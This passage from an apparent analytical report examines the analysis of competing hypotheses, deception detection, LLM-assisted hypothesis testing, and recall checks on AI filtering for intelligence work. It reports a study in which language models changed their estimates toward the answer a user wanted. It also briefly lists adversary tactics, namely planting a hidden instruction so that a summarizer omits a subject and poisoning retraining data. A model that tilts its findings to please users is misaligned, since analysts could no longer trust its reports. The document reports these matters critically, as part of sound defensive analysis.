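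Deleting weak evidence in the fourth step can cause a similar loss. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, point out that a deceiver may fake strong indicators of the false story and hide those of the true one. The remaining clues may be weak on their own but important together. For example, suppose the hospital and the leave stay hidden, but the analyst has five independent details that are each twice as likely under H2. Their combined likelihood ratio is 32, which raises the probability of H2 from 10% to 78%. An analyst who deletes all five as too weak stays at 10%.

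### What the experiments found

In an early test, Robert Folker, an American Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches for a January 2000 Joint Military Intelligence College paper. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he found that ACH offered significant advantages. The Federation's account includes no sample size or scores, so it is hard to tell how much weight the result deserves.

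*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner's team gave 24 people evidence that favoured one hypothesis at first and another later. ACH reduced the bias among participants without analytic experience but not among those with it, partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with. ACH did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. These results are not very reliable, because so few participants were divided among four conditions.

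The most informative test with working analysts came from Mandel and colleagues, who randomly assigned 50 British analysts to two groups of 25. One group took a half-day course in ACH and had to use the method. The other could use any approach and took the course afterwards. Both groups judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he was under 40. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46%. Dhami and colleagues later examined the same analysts' written work.

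| Measure | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

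The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the last three are not. ACH made analysts much better at recognizing which facts were useful, yet their answers were no more accurate. Answering with random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, so neither group did very well.

The scoring may explain part of this. The five-point scale turns precise percentages into rough categories, and 20 of the 25 ACH users tied at least two tribes, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could check. ACH also has no step for base rates, such as the sizes of the tribes, and its users mostly ignored them. Few users followed the method exactly. Only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 combined evidence for and against. The experiment therefore shows how well ACH works as newly trained analysts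 use it, and the results may differ if they follow every step.

Later experiments used different people and tasks:

- Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. Neither improved accuracy or helped people deal with related items of evidence.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six graffiti cases and asked whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible. The evidence came from informants of varying reliability, which made it more like intelligence. ACH users' judgments were no more coherent than those of a group without a technique. The experiment did not measure accuracy.
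- Whitesmith (2019), as Karvetski and Mandel report, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people see evidence.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students information about either ACH or bias in general, then a criminal case. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce.

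The pattern is fairly consistent, but Mandel co-wrote four of these papers, and two of them describe the same 50 analysts. More tests by other researchers would help.

There is also little evidence on how well structured techniques in general work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a study from the research organization RAND, found that American agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved analysis. In a limited sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest. The techniques might have caused this, or analysts might use them on questions that have more possible outcomes. Some of the publications also left their key assumptions or reasoning unclear. Artner and colleagues drew no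 firm conclusion about the techniques' value.

Other ways of improving judgment have done better. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to organize evidence for Bayesian problems. The share who chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable in all eight problems rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% immediately afterwards. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the reduction to 61%. However, averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, so the 61% overstates what the analysts knew.

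In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still recommend keeping the established techniques and adding probabilistic forecasting to them.

### What defenders can reply

Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 review by Coulthart that considered ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible. They reject that conclusion because the studies were weak and their findings mixed.

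Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that the test subjects were inexperienced. The British analysts averaged 14 months in the job and had only just learned ACH, and several other studies used students or members of the public. Heuer expected analysts to absorb the method with practice. However, the experienced participants in the 2008 study did not benefit from it either. A test with analysts who have used ACH for years would be more convincing.

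The tasks were also unrealistic. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This argument is persuasive for scoring evidence but much less so for generating hypotheses. The British analysts received all four hypotheses in the instructions, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its main benefit in detecting deception.

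The other common defence is that the matrix leaves an auditable record. Colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell they dispute, and a reviewer can later see which items the analyst relied on. But in the experiment, only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that matched their revised matrix. For the other nine, the matrix was an unreliable record of why they had reached their conclusion. A supervisor can still see such a mismatch and ask about it, which is harder when the analyst has not written the reasoning down.

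None of these findings show whether ACH helps people detect deception. The British experiment deliberately ruled out deception by telling participants that the captured man had taken a truth serum.

### Versions designed for deception

Heuer included some protection against deception in the original method. He warned analysts not to reject deception merely because they had seen no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. He advised keeping an unproven hypothesis in the matrix until evidence disproves it or a systematic search finds nothing to support it. He also suggested noting how easily an adversary could fake or hide each item of evidence.

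Heuer's example was India's nuclear tests in 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argued that if they had used ACH, they would have included the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence of it. This is plausible, but Heuer made the argument after the event.

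Stech and Elsässer made deception central to the method. Their version, ACH-CD (for counter-deception), starts with hypotheses about what the adversary may be doing. Software generates them for battlefield problems, and analysts supply them for strategic ones. The method then turns the hypotheses into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with the probability that each leads to others. Software calculates which observations would best separate the hypotheses, producing a list of what a deceiver must hide and the analyst must therefore look for. The list can also help to distinguish a misleading report or sensor from a coordinated deception, and show when analysts should consider new hypotheses.

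They designed it to prevent four errors that Pope and colleagues summarize: analysts miss an anomaly, blame it on a collection gap or processing error, fail to recognize it as a sign of deception, or fail to consider whether deception would serve the adversary's goals. Machine processing probably makes the second error more tempting, as when the sergeant's complaint looks like a mistranslation.

An analyst can use the main idea without the software by asking what each item of evidence would look like if the adversary had planted it, or what the adversary would have done to hide it. Suppose there is also a video of a train carrying the brigade's tanks away.

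| Item | If the withdrawal is real | If the state is feigning it | Ease of faking or hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The state is describing its plans | The state wants its neighbour to relax | Very easy to fake |
| Video of the train | The tanks reach their home barracks | The tanks unload at the next station | Fairly easy to fake |
| Hospital moving forward | Perhaps an exercise | A real preparation the state failed to hide | Hard to hide from satellites |
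| Cancelled leave | The brigade needs everyone for the move | A real preparation the state failed to hide | Hard to hide from soldiers' families |

Without this step, the analyst might think the video is five times as likely with a real withdrawal as with a feigned one, which would reduce the chance that the withdrawal is feigned from 77% to 40%. But a state feigning a withdrawal would want people to film the train. If the video is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 77%. The analyst can also use the table to find a better test, which is to look for the tanks at their home barracks.

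A deception hypothesis has to be specific, or ACH will favour it automatically. Suppose the analyst adds a hypothesis that the state is deceiving its neighbour in some unspecified way. Nothing contradicts it, so it scores 0 and beats both of the others. A Bayesian calculation reduces this problem because the analyst has to say how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis, and a hypothesis that allows almost anything can't make any particular observation very likely. "The state is feigning a withdrawal to cover an attack" is more useful because it predicts that hospitals, fuel and ammunition will move forward, which the analyst can check.

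Pope and colleagues propose a version called ACH-SL, which keeps weak evidence and lets analysts record how uncertain they are about it. It is unclear whether anyone has tested either version with analysts who faced a real or simulated deception. Stech and Elsässer applied theirs to the Battle of Midway, whose outcome they already knew.

### What machine selection makes worse

Vague scoring and neglected base rates would cause problems even if analysts read every report. Machine selection mainly affects the list of evidence by omitting items, presenting copies as separate items and favouring whatever the analyst searched for first.

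Missing items are the most serious problem. Suppose the hospital item and the cancelled-leave item each have the 36% chance of reaching the analyst calculated earlier for an odd detail, and that their chances are independent. There is then a 41% chance that neither reaches the analyst, which leaves H2 at 10%. H2 rises above 50% only if the hospital item reaches the analyst, which happens 36% of the time.

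The sixth step offers little protection, because analysts use it to question items already in the matrix. The second step is more useful if analysts do it before they read the summary. They can write down what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true, then search the original reports for mentions of hospitals, leave and ammunition.

Counting copies of a report as independent evidence causes a different error. Suppose a news site reports that the brigade's tanks are leaving, and the analyst considers the report twice as likely if the withdrawal is real. Counted once, the report reduces the chance of a feigned withdrawal from 77% to 63%. If three other outlets copy the story and the analyst treats all four reports as independent, the chance falls to 17%. The ACH ranking also reverses, because each report adds −1 under H2, which takes it from −1 to −5 while H1 stays at −3.

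People seem prone to this mistake even when they can see the repetition. Karvetski and Mandel report that in their 2020 experiment with Irwin, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. Analysts should therefore trace reports to their origins and give each origin only one row in the matrix.

The first query can bias the evidence list before ACH begins, because a search about withdrawal mostly returns reports about withdrawal. Heuer designed the matrix to stop analysts from testing only their favourite explanation, but it can't do that if the search has already selected evidence for that explanation. Adding a deception hypothesis after the search adds a column to the matrix, but the search will have collected little evidence for testing it.

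The search also affects how much the evidence should count. In a district with dozens of units, some vehicles leave the border every week. A search for departures will therefore find one whether or not the brigade is withdrawing, so the likelihood ratio of the result is close to 1. An analyst who forgets that the report came from such a search may score it as strong evidence against deception.

Running a separate search for each hypothesis would reduce this bias, whether a person or a language model fills in the matrix. Analysts should record the query that found each item, because a search for suspicious behaviour among thousands of calls will also nearly always find something.

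## Language models that generate and test hypotheses for the analyst

An ACH matrix with five hypotheses and 150 items of evidence has 750 cells, which would take an analyst more than six hours to score at 30 seconds each. An LLM could do it in minutes, so some practitioners argue that analysts could now apply structured techniques to every judgment instead of just a few important ones.

### Who makes the claim

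An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that testing alternative hypotheses used to be slow and laborious, but that AI tools can now do it "at scale". In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk about cyber-threat analysis, Roberts (2025) similarly argued that LLMs make possible the techniques that analysts "should do, but often can't".

In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners building an intelligence team around AI say good tools let an analyst quickly carry out and record every step of the work. They have a stake in the idea and acknowledge that they don't yet have a long track record. They leave judgment to people because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer. If it isn't, a written justification in each cell of a matrix is less useful for checking than it looks.

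IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, has funded a less ambitious tool. Its *REASON BAA Release* (2023) describes software that reads an analyst's draft, points to evidence the analyst has not considered and helps determine which explanation has the strongest support. The program's manager told DefenseScoop that this is harder than checking grammar because reasoning about complex issues has no comparable formal rules. IARPA planned to have an independent team test whether the software helps analysts, but it is unclear whether any results are public.

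### How such a tool works

In an early experiment described in Lawfare, the writers gave ChatGPT Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They had to supply the background because the model's training data ended in 2021, and they found its output superficial without careful prompting.

A current tool can find the background itself. Take the state that announces a brigade is leaving the border:

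1. The model proposes hypotheses, such as a real withdrawal, a feigned one that covers an attack, and a routine rotation of troops.
2. It searches the reports for relevant passages and turns each into a row, such as "a field hospital moved towards the border", with a link to the source.
3. It judges whether each row supports or contradicts each hypothesis. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, describe a system that then puts the rows that best separate the hypotheses at the top.
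4. It lists the assumptions behind the scores, for example that the hospital is there to treat casualties and not to take part in an exercise.
5. In a separate run, it argues against the leading hypothesis.

A model told to object will usually produce an objection, whether or not it has a good one. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for finding software faults in heavy vehicles. It sensibly requires each AI agent either to give evidence against its own explanation or to state that it found none.

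### Whether the techniques help the models

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested this with a benchmark called HypoArena. They took 988 cases from research papers, financial analyses, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models each proposed hypotheses worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings.

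The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points, and its win share fell from 72% to 57%. Across all the models, however, initial strength was only weakly related to whether a model benefited.

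The type of case seems to matter more. The models could submit several hypotheses in three of the six fields and submitted only one in the other three. Counting the changes in Zhong and colleagues' published ratings shows a clear pattern, although some are tiny.

| Field | Hypotheses requested | Models that did better with the techniques | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Several | 12 | 3 |
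| Financial analysis | Several | 11 | 4 |
| IT operations | Several | 10 | 5 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 | 10 |
| Social science | One | 4 | 11 |
| Biomedical science | One | 2 | 13 |

One possible reason is that many of the techniques are meant to widen the range of explanations, which helps little when a model can submit only one. The fields also differ in other ways, so this is a guess. If it is right, the result is fairly encouraging for intelligence, where analysts usually want several explanations.

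Zhong and colleagues also noticed a failure they call candidate compression. In several cases, models using the techniques generated many explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. A tool for detecting deception should therefore show the analyst every hypothesis the model generated, because the deception hypothesis may be one that was left out.

The ratings measure how well grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses seemed, not whether they were true. Overall, human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judging model did, but they agreed with it much less in biomedical science. The benchmark did not test how planted evidence affects the models, or measure the effect of ACH separately from the other techniques.

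### Comparisons with people

An agency would learn more from an experiment in which some analysts used a structured technique with a model and others used it without one. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) makes a looser comparison between GPT-4's work on ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and that of online workers in an earlier study, using an answer key that contained 15 hypotheses.

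| Who did the analysis | Relevant facts covered | Hypotheses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 17 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-4, free to choose its approach | 6 | 10 of 15 |
| GPT-4, following set steps | 9 | 3 of 15 |

GPT-4 thought of more explanations than the workers but was much worse at recording the evidence. It covered six facts in the free approach, all of them incompletely. In one example from the study, the answer key describes cheques drawn on a particular account at a named bank, which an investigator could check against bank records. An extracted version says only that two people have "financial ties", which would be of little use to an investigator.

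Following set steps made GPT-4 cover more of the facts but omit most of the hypotheses, which is another reason not to assume that more structure helps. The test was small and compared an old model with novices, so the results are weak evidence about current models or trained analysts.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people made decisions with AI recommendations. Showing them an LLM's analysis of each factor did not significantly improve their performance. They did better when an algorithm chose which analysis to show them. The experiment did not involve structured techniques, but it suggests that giving an analyst all 750 completed cells may not help much.

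### Why a model may not be an independent check

A colleague who reviews an analyst's judgment may have read other reports and may have no stake in which answer is chosen. A model often lacks both kinds of independence.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a model's answer depends on which answer the user wants. They created price data for 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a true average increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period. They gave the same data to 14 models and asked them either to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. Most models received each request 30 times. The test produced 2,160 responses, including those to a second version of the data relabelled as retail sales.

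The researchers measured how far a model gave way when asked to show that there was no increase:

Compliance = (neutral estimate − pressured estimate) ÷ neutral estimate

For example, a model that estimates 4% after the neutral request and 1% under pressure has a compliance of 0.75. The pressure greatly reduced the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models in the test. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request often had the highest compliance. An agency that chooses its model by accuracy alone could therefore get one that is unusually easy to influence.

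One objection is that "show that" asks for advocacy, so the models did as they were told. Allen and Peterson reply that a model may present its findings charitably but should not change them. Their reply is convincing if the user treats the result as analysis. But the requests were blunt, so the experiment does not show how models respond to subtler cues, such as a draft that already favours one answer. It also involved statistics rather than intelligence reports, and companies have since released newer models.

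This weakness would help a deceiver who exploits something the analyst already believes. An analyst who expects the brigade to leave may ask the model for evidence that it is leaving. The request then pushes the model toward the conclusion the deceiver wants.

Neutral wording does not restore missing evidence. If the filter removed evidence of the field hospital and the cancelled leave, ten models given the same file will all miss it.

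A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each choose correctly between two hypotheses 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* treats agreement between agents that used different methods as corroboration. This is reasonable if the methods catch different mistakes, but one planted report could mislead them all. *Analytica* (2026) compared several LLM-based methods of analysis and found clusters of methods that tended to agree. The researchers suggest that some methods may share biases inherited from the same underlying model, and that the best methods may agree because they are getting closer to the truth. An analyst who sees only the agreement can't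 tell which explanation is right.

### What a model may do better

The strongest argument for these tools is that they suggest explanations analysts have neglected. GPT-4 produced ten hypotheses to the workers' four, which is weak evidence for this, but an extra hypothesis takes little effort to consider. Even if a model is wrong about the brigade, its output can still remind an analyst that troop rotations happen every spring.

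A model might also apply one standard to every cell, whereas a person who scores hundreds of them will get tired and become less consistent. But ChatGPT gave different answers when researchers repeated a question, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. In the study, *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 business hypotheses. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, compared with about 50% for guessing. They used free versions of ChatGPT, and stronger models may be more consistent. An agency could have a model score the matrix several times and send the cells that change to an analyst.

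The clearest advantage is probably that software can repeat the exercise when the evidence changes. If a source turns out to be a double agent, it can remove his reports and recalculate every matrix that used them. A new run without the discredited reports also avoids the lingering impressions that Heuer described in people. In one of Vink and colleagues' demonstrations, a lawyer sets aside one report by an inspector general, which removes half the evidence for a claim. GroundWork also marks a summary as out of date when the underlying argument changes.

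### Designs that keep the benefit

Analysts can write their own hypotheses before they see the model's, so that its list adds to their thinking instead of replacing it. In GroundWork's intelligence demonstration, an analyst first writes two opposing judgments about whether the United States can close a gap in its supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. The system then compares both judgments with five public reports. Most of the evidence fits both, which a summary of the reports could easily have left out.

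GroundWork links each item of evidence to its source passage and adds a model's proposed change to the argument only when a person accepts it. The links can show how narrow the evidence is. In a medical demonstration, 16 items supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, but 12 of them came from four studies of mice.

Vink and colleagues showed the system to four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology, in sessions of about an hour. The experts liked having a lasting record they could trace to its sources. But they pointed out that knowing an item supports a claim does not tell them how much weight to give it. The lawyer gives more weight to a higher court, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review. The consultant worried about losing control, because organizing the documents was also a way to understand them. None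 of the four worked in intelligence, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone reached better conclusions.

To hide from the model which answer is preferred, the analyst should not only ask a neutral question but also start a new session, leave out the draft, list the hypotheses in random order and supply evidence from a separate search for each one.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Testing so far |
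|---|---|---|
| The analyst writes hypotheses first | The model's list limits the analyst's thinking | Vink and colleagues demonstrated it but did not test its effect |
| The model doesn't know the preferred answer | The model follows the user's framing | Allen and Peterson's neutral request is a close test, but only for data analysis |
| The analyst asks for the case for, the case against and a neutral assessment, then compares them | The model follows the user's framing | Allen and Peterson suggest it but did not test it as a remedy |
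| Every cell links to the original | The model distorts or invents evidence | Four experts valued source links, but nobody measured accuracy |
| Software selects which analysis to show | People rely too much on the AI | The experiment in *From Text to Trust* found better decisions and less over-reliance |

Adding agents may be a poor use of money. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared one agent with several at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. The group took about three times as long and cost twice as much, with no gain in quality. Engineers valued the evidence in the reports even when they rejected the proposed cause. An agency could instead pay analysts to check the few cells that decide the ranking and to search the original reports for evidence the model never received.

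## Checking the assumptions built into AI collection and filtering

A key assumptions check that covers assumptions about both the software and the adversary can help an analyst decide where to search the original reports for missing evidence.

### The check and its standard example

The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*, a training manual, teaches the check in four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
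2. List everything that has to be true for the judgment to hold, including things nobody has said aloud.
3. Challenge each item by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the assumptions the judgment can't do without, and work out what information would show that one of them is wrong.

*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the primer, lists five questions to ask about each assumption. How confident are the analysts in it, and why? What might undermine it? Have they treated an open question as settled? Was it true in the past but less so now? Would the judgment change much if it were wrong?

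The primer's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, which killed ten people and wounded three between 2 and 24 October, according to Washingtonian (2012). Investigators at first looked for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The primer splits that description into five assumptions and rates each one. The last column shows what turned out to be true.

| Assumption | The primer's rating | Outcome |
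|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely | False. The Nation's *October 2, 2002* names two people, John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo |
| He is white | Likely, but less certain | False. Both were Black |
| He has military training | Possible | True of Muhammad, who had been in the army |
| He drives a white van | Possible, but needs further scrutiny | False. They drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

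The check would have shown investigators that they should not rely on the van or the suspect's race. But it rates "acting alone" as highly likely, and that assumption was also wrong. The rating was reasonable given earlier cases, and it would have done little harm as long as investigators kept looking at pairs of suspects.

Using likely assumptions as a filter is more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had given the five assumptions probabilities of 95%, 90%, 75%, 60% and 50%. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five are true is 19%. A search limited to people who fit the whole description would miss the right suspect about four times in five. Police checked the Caprice's number plates several times during the attacks and let the car go.

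### Whether the check changes judgments

There is very little evidence that a key assumptions check changes analysts' judgments. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 American intelligence products and found one built around such a check. It examined four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if that assumption was wrong. An appendix recorded the analysts' confidence and any dissent. The reviewers thought the check had helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes. They also thought that a memo from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, relied on a questionable assumption and would have benefited from a check.

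Neither finding shows that the check improved accuracy, because the reviewers assessed the quality of the papers, not whether the papers' judgments proved right. The count may also be too low, since analysts can use the check without it showing in the finished text.

Pherson, who developed the standard deception checklist, has written that about one in four assumptions fails under careful examination. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, a guide to the technique from Product on Purpose, describes this as a practitioner's observation that can't be traced to a study. The closest experiment is probably the British test of ACH, in which trained analysts were much more likely to check whether their conclusion depended on an assumption but were no more accurate. Artner and colleagues also cite studies of devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. In some of these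 studies, the practice made people more confident in the view they already preferred. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test of the key assumptions check itself.

Assumptions about software are easier to test than assumptions about people. An agency can run a known telephone call through its filter and check whether the filter lets it through, but nobody can rerun a foreign leader's decision.

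### Assumptions in the processing chain

The table applies the check to each step of the processing chain. Most of the entries on what a deceiver could do are plausible but undocumented.

| Step | Hidden assumption | How it could be false | How a deceiver could make it false | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The feeds include the places where the truth would show | Officers discuss the real plan in an app nobody collects | Send real orders by courier and false ones by telephone | List where each hypothesis would leave traces, then check which of those places the feeds cover |
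| Translation | The English keeps the words the filter needs | "Cucumbers", Russian slang for shells, comes out as vegetables | Agree on new code words | Seed recordings that use slang and dialect |
| Filtering | The query names the right thing | The analyst searches for signs of an attack, and the build-up is a show | Give a unit or operation a new name | Run a query based on a rival hypothesis |
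| Filtering and ranking | The training data resemble today's adversary | The army has new commanders, equipment or habits | Repeat an exercise until the model treats mobilization as routine | Compare recall on recent and older items |
| Ranking | A low rank means an item is unimportant | The revealing call uses none of the expected words | Fill the top of the queue with planted documents | Sample the discards at random |
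| Summarization | Silence means absence | An earlier step removed the evidence, or the summary left it out | Plant a hidden instruction to omit a subject | Count what each step rejected, and see whether seeded items reach the summary |
| Every step | The model has not changed since its last test | The supplier has updated it | Plant material in data used for retraining | Rerun a fixed set of items after every change |

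The collection assumption is the hardest to test because analyzing the collected material cannot reveal what the feeds never included. Analysts need a different kind of source, and Mulligan argues that AI makes human agents more valuable for corroborating technical collection. The Defense Intelligence Agency also advises analysts to ask when and how often collection occurs, and whether the target knows what overhead imagery can do. If an adversary knows that a satellite passes at ten every morning, it can hide its activity at that time, so a month of photographs showing nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened.

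A query can also contain an assumption. The agency's primer warns against questions that presuppose their answer, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?"

A ranking model may also learn from which reports analysts opened in the past. Egypt mobilized repeatedly in 1973 before it attacked. If analysts had stopped opening reports of these mobilizations, a model trained on their behaviour would probably have ranked reports of the final one low as well.

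Testers should compare results item by item to find out whether an updated model has become worse. Suppose the old model passes 160 of 200 calls known to be relevant and the new one passes 162. The new model may have gained 17 calls and lost 15, and all 15 lost calls may be in the same dialect.

### Seeding known items

To measure recall, testers need to know how many relevant items there were to find, which they seldom know for real traffic. They can get around this by adding relevant items themselves.

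Suppose testers make 50 copies of an old week's traffic and add to each copy one recording that contains a clue about missing ammunition. They use separate copies because 50 similar remarks in one week would no longer be unusual, and a summary would be more likely to mention them. They run each copy through the whole chain. In this illustration, the clue survives translation in 45 copies, triage in 36 and summarization in 18.

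Recall for the whole chain is 18 ÷ 50, or 36%. With only 50 recordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%. Summarization lost 18 clues, twice as many as triage, so the agency should probably fix summarization first.

Recall also determines how much silence is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the week's traffic contains such a clue, and the summary mentions none. If recall is 36%, the chance falls only to 39%:

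(0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) ≈ 0.39

If recall were 95%, the same silence would reduce the chance to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on the seeds. Testers who write clear sentences and record them in a quiet room will measure recall for clear details, which may be several times higher than recall for mumbled ones. Real calls from past deceptions, with the names and dates changed, would probably make better seeds. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of clue the testers thought to include.

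Seeding live traffic with fictional reports would also test the analysts. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were fictional. A fictional intelligence report could end up in a real assessment, so somebody would have to keep a list of the seeded reports and remove them all afterwards.

### Running a second search

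Analysts can also run a different query or model on the same traffic and read what each search found that the other missed. Changing the query tests whether the original described the right target, while changing only the model tests whether the original model was the problem.

Suppose one search finds 60 relevant calls, another finds 50, and 30 calls appear in both. The 20 that only the second search found may share a feature, such as a nickname for the unit, that the analyst can add to the first query.

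The overlap can also be used to estimate how many relevant calls both searches missed, by the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The first search caught 30 of the 50 calls that the second found, so its recall is about 60%. It found 60 calls in all, so the total number of relevant calls is about 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. The two searches found 80 different calls between them, which leaves about 20 that neither found.

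The estimate is valid only if the searches miss calls independently, and two language models probably don't. Suppose there are 100 relevant calls, half of them clear and half garbled, and each search independently finds 90% of the clear ones and 10% of the garbled ones. Each search will find 50 calls, and about 41 of those will be found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61. The searches found 59 between them, so they seem to have missed only two when they missed 41.

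Paired searches should therefore differ as much as possible. An analyst could compare the results of a dense retriever run on English translations with those of a linguist's keyword search of the original texts.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a simpler way to check for missed documents, called an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side usually has to give the other relevant material from its files, and companies often use keywords or trained software to find it in large collections of email. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the documents that the search or the reviewers rejected to see whether any are relevant.

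An elusion test samples the documents set aside as irrelevant and measures the share that are in fact relevant, called the elusion rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's commentary, describes a court ruling that such a test was a reasonable and proportionate check on agreed keywords. According to Sidley, another law firm, the set-aside documents include both those that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and rejected. Intelligence agencies should also sample both groups, because analysts can dismiss a revealing report just as a filter can.

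A patent dispute over fans worn around the neck shows how a low elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, can still mean many missed documents. According to the court record on FindLaw, Deal Genius, one of the companies, sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two that were relevant. That rate of 0.08% suggests about 490 missed documents in the whole pile, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,800.

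Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. If the searches had found 500 relevant documents and missed 490, recall would be only about 50%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant, since some may have been marked by mistake.

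Finding nothing in the sample does not mean that nothing is there. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that n random items include none is about:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an analyst reads n random discards and finds nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on the true share of relevant items is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 discards, the true share could still be about 1%, or 100 relevant items in a pile of 10,000.

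| Discards read, out of 10,000 | Relevant items that could remain if the sample contains none (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample includes one particular report |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | About 28 | 10% |
| 3,000 | About 8 | 30% |

Sampling is therefore good at limiting routine loss, such as the mistranslated calls discussed earlier. But if a single report would expose the deception, an analyst would have to read 9,500 discards for a 95% chance of finding it. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes a related problem in software-assisted document review. When relevant documents are very rare, measuring recall and precision from random samples takes a lot of reading.

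Analysts can improve their odds of finding a clue by sampling more heavily where a lapse seems likely. If 500 of the discarded calls came from the battalion at the border, reading 300 of them would give a 60% chance of finding a clue among those 500. But the choice of battalion is another assumption, so some of the sample should still come from all the discarded calls.

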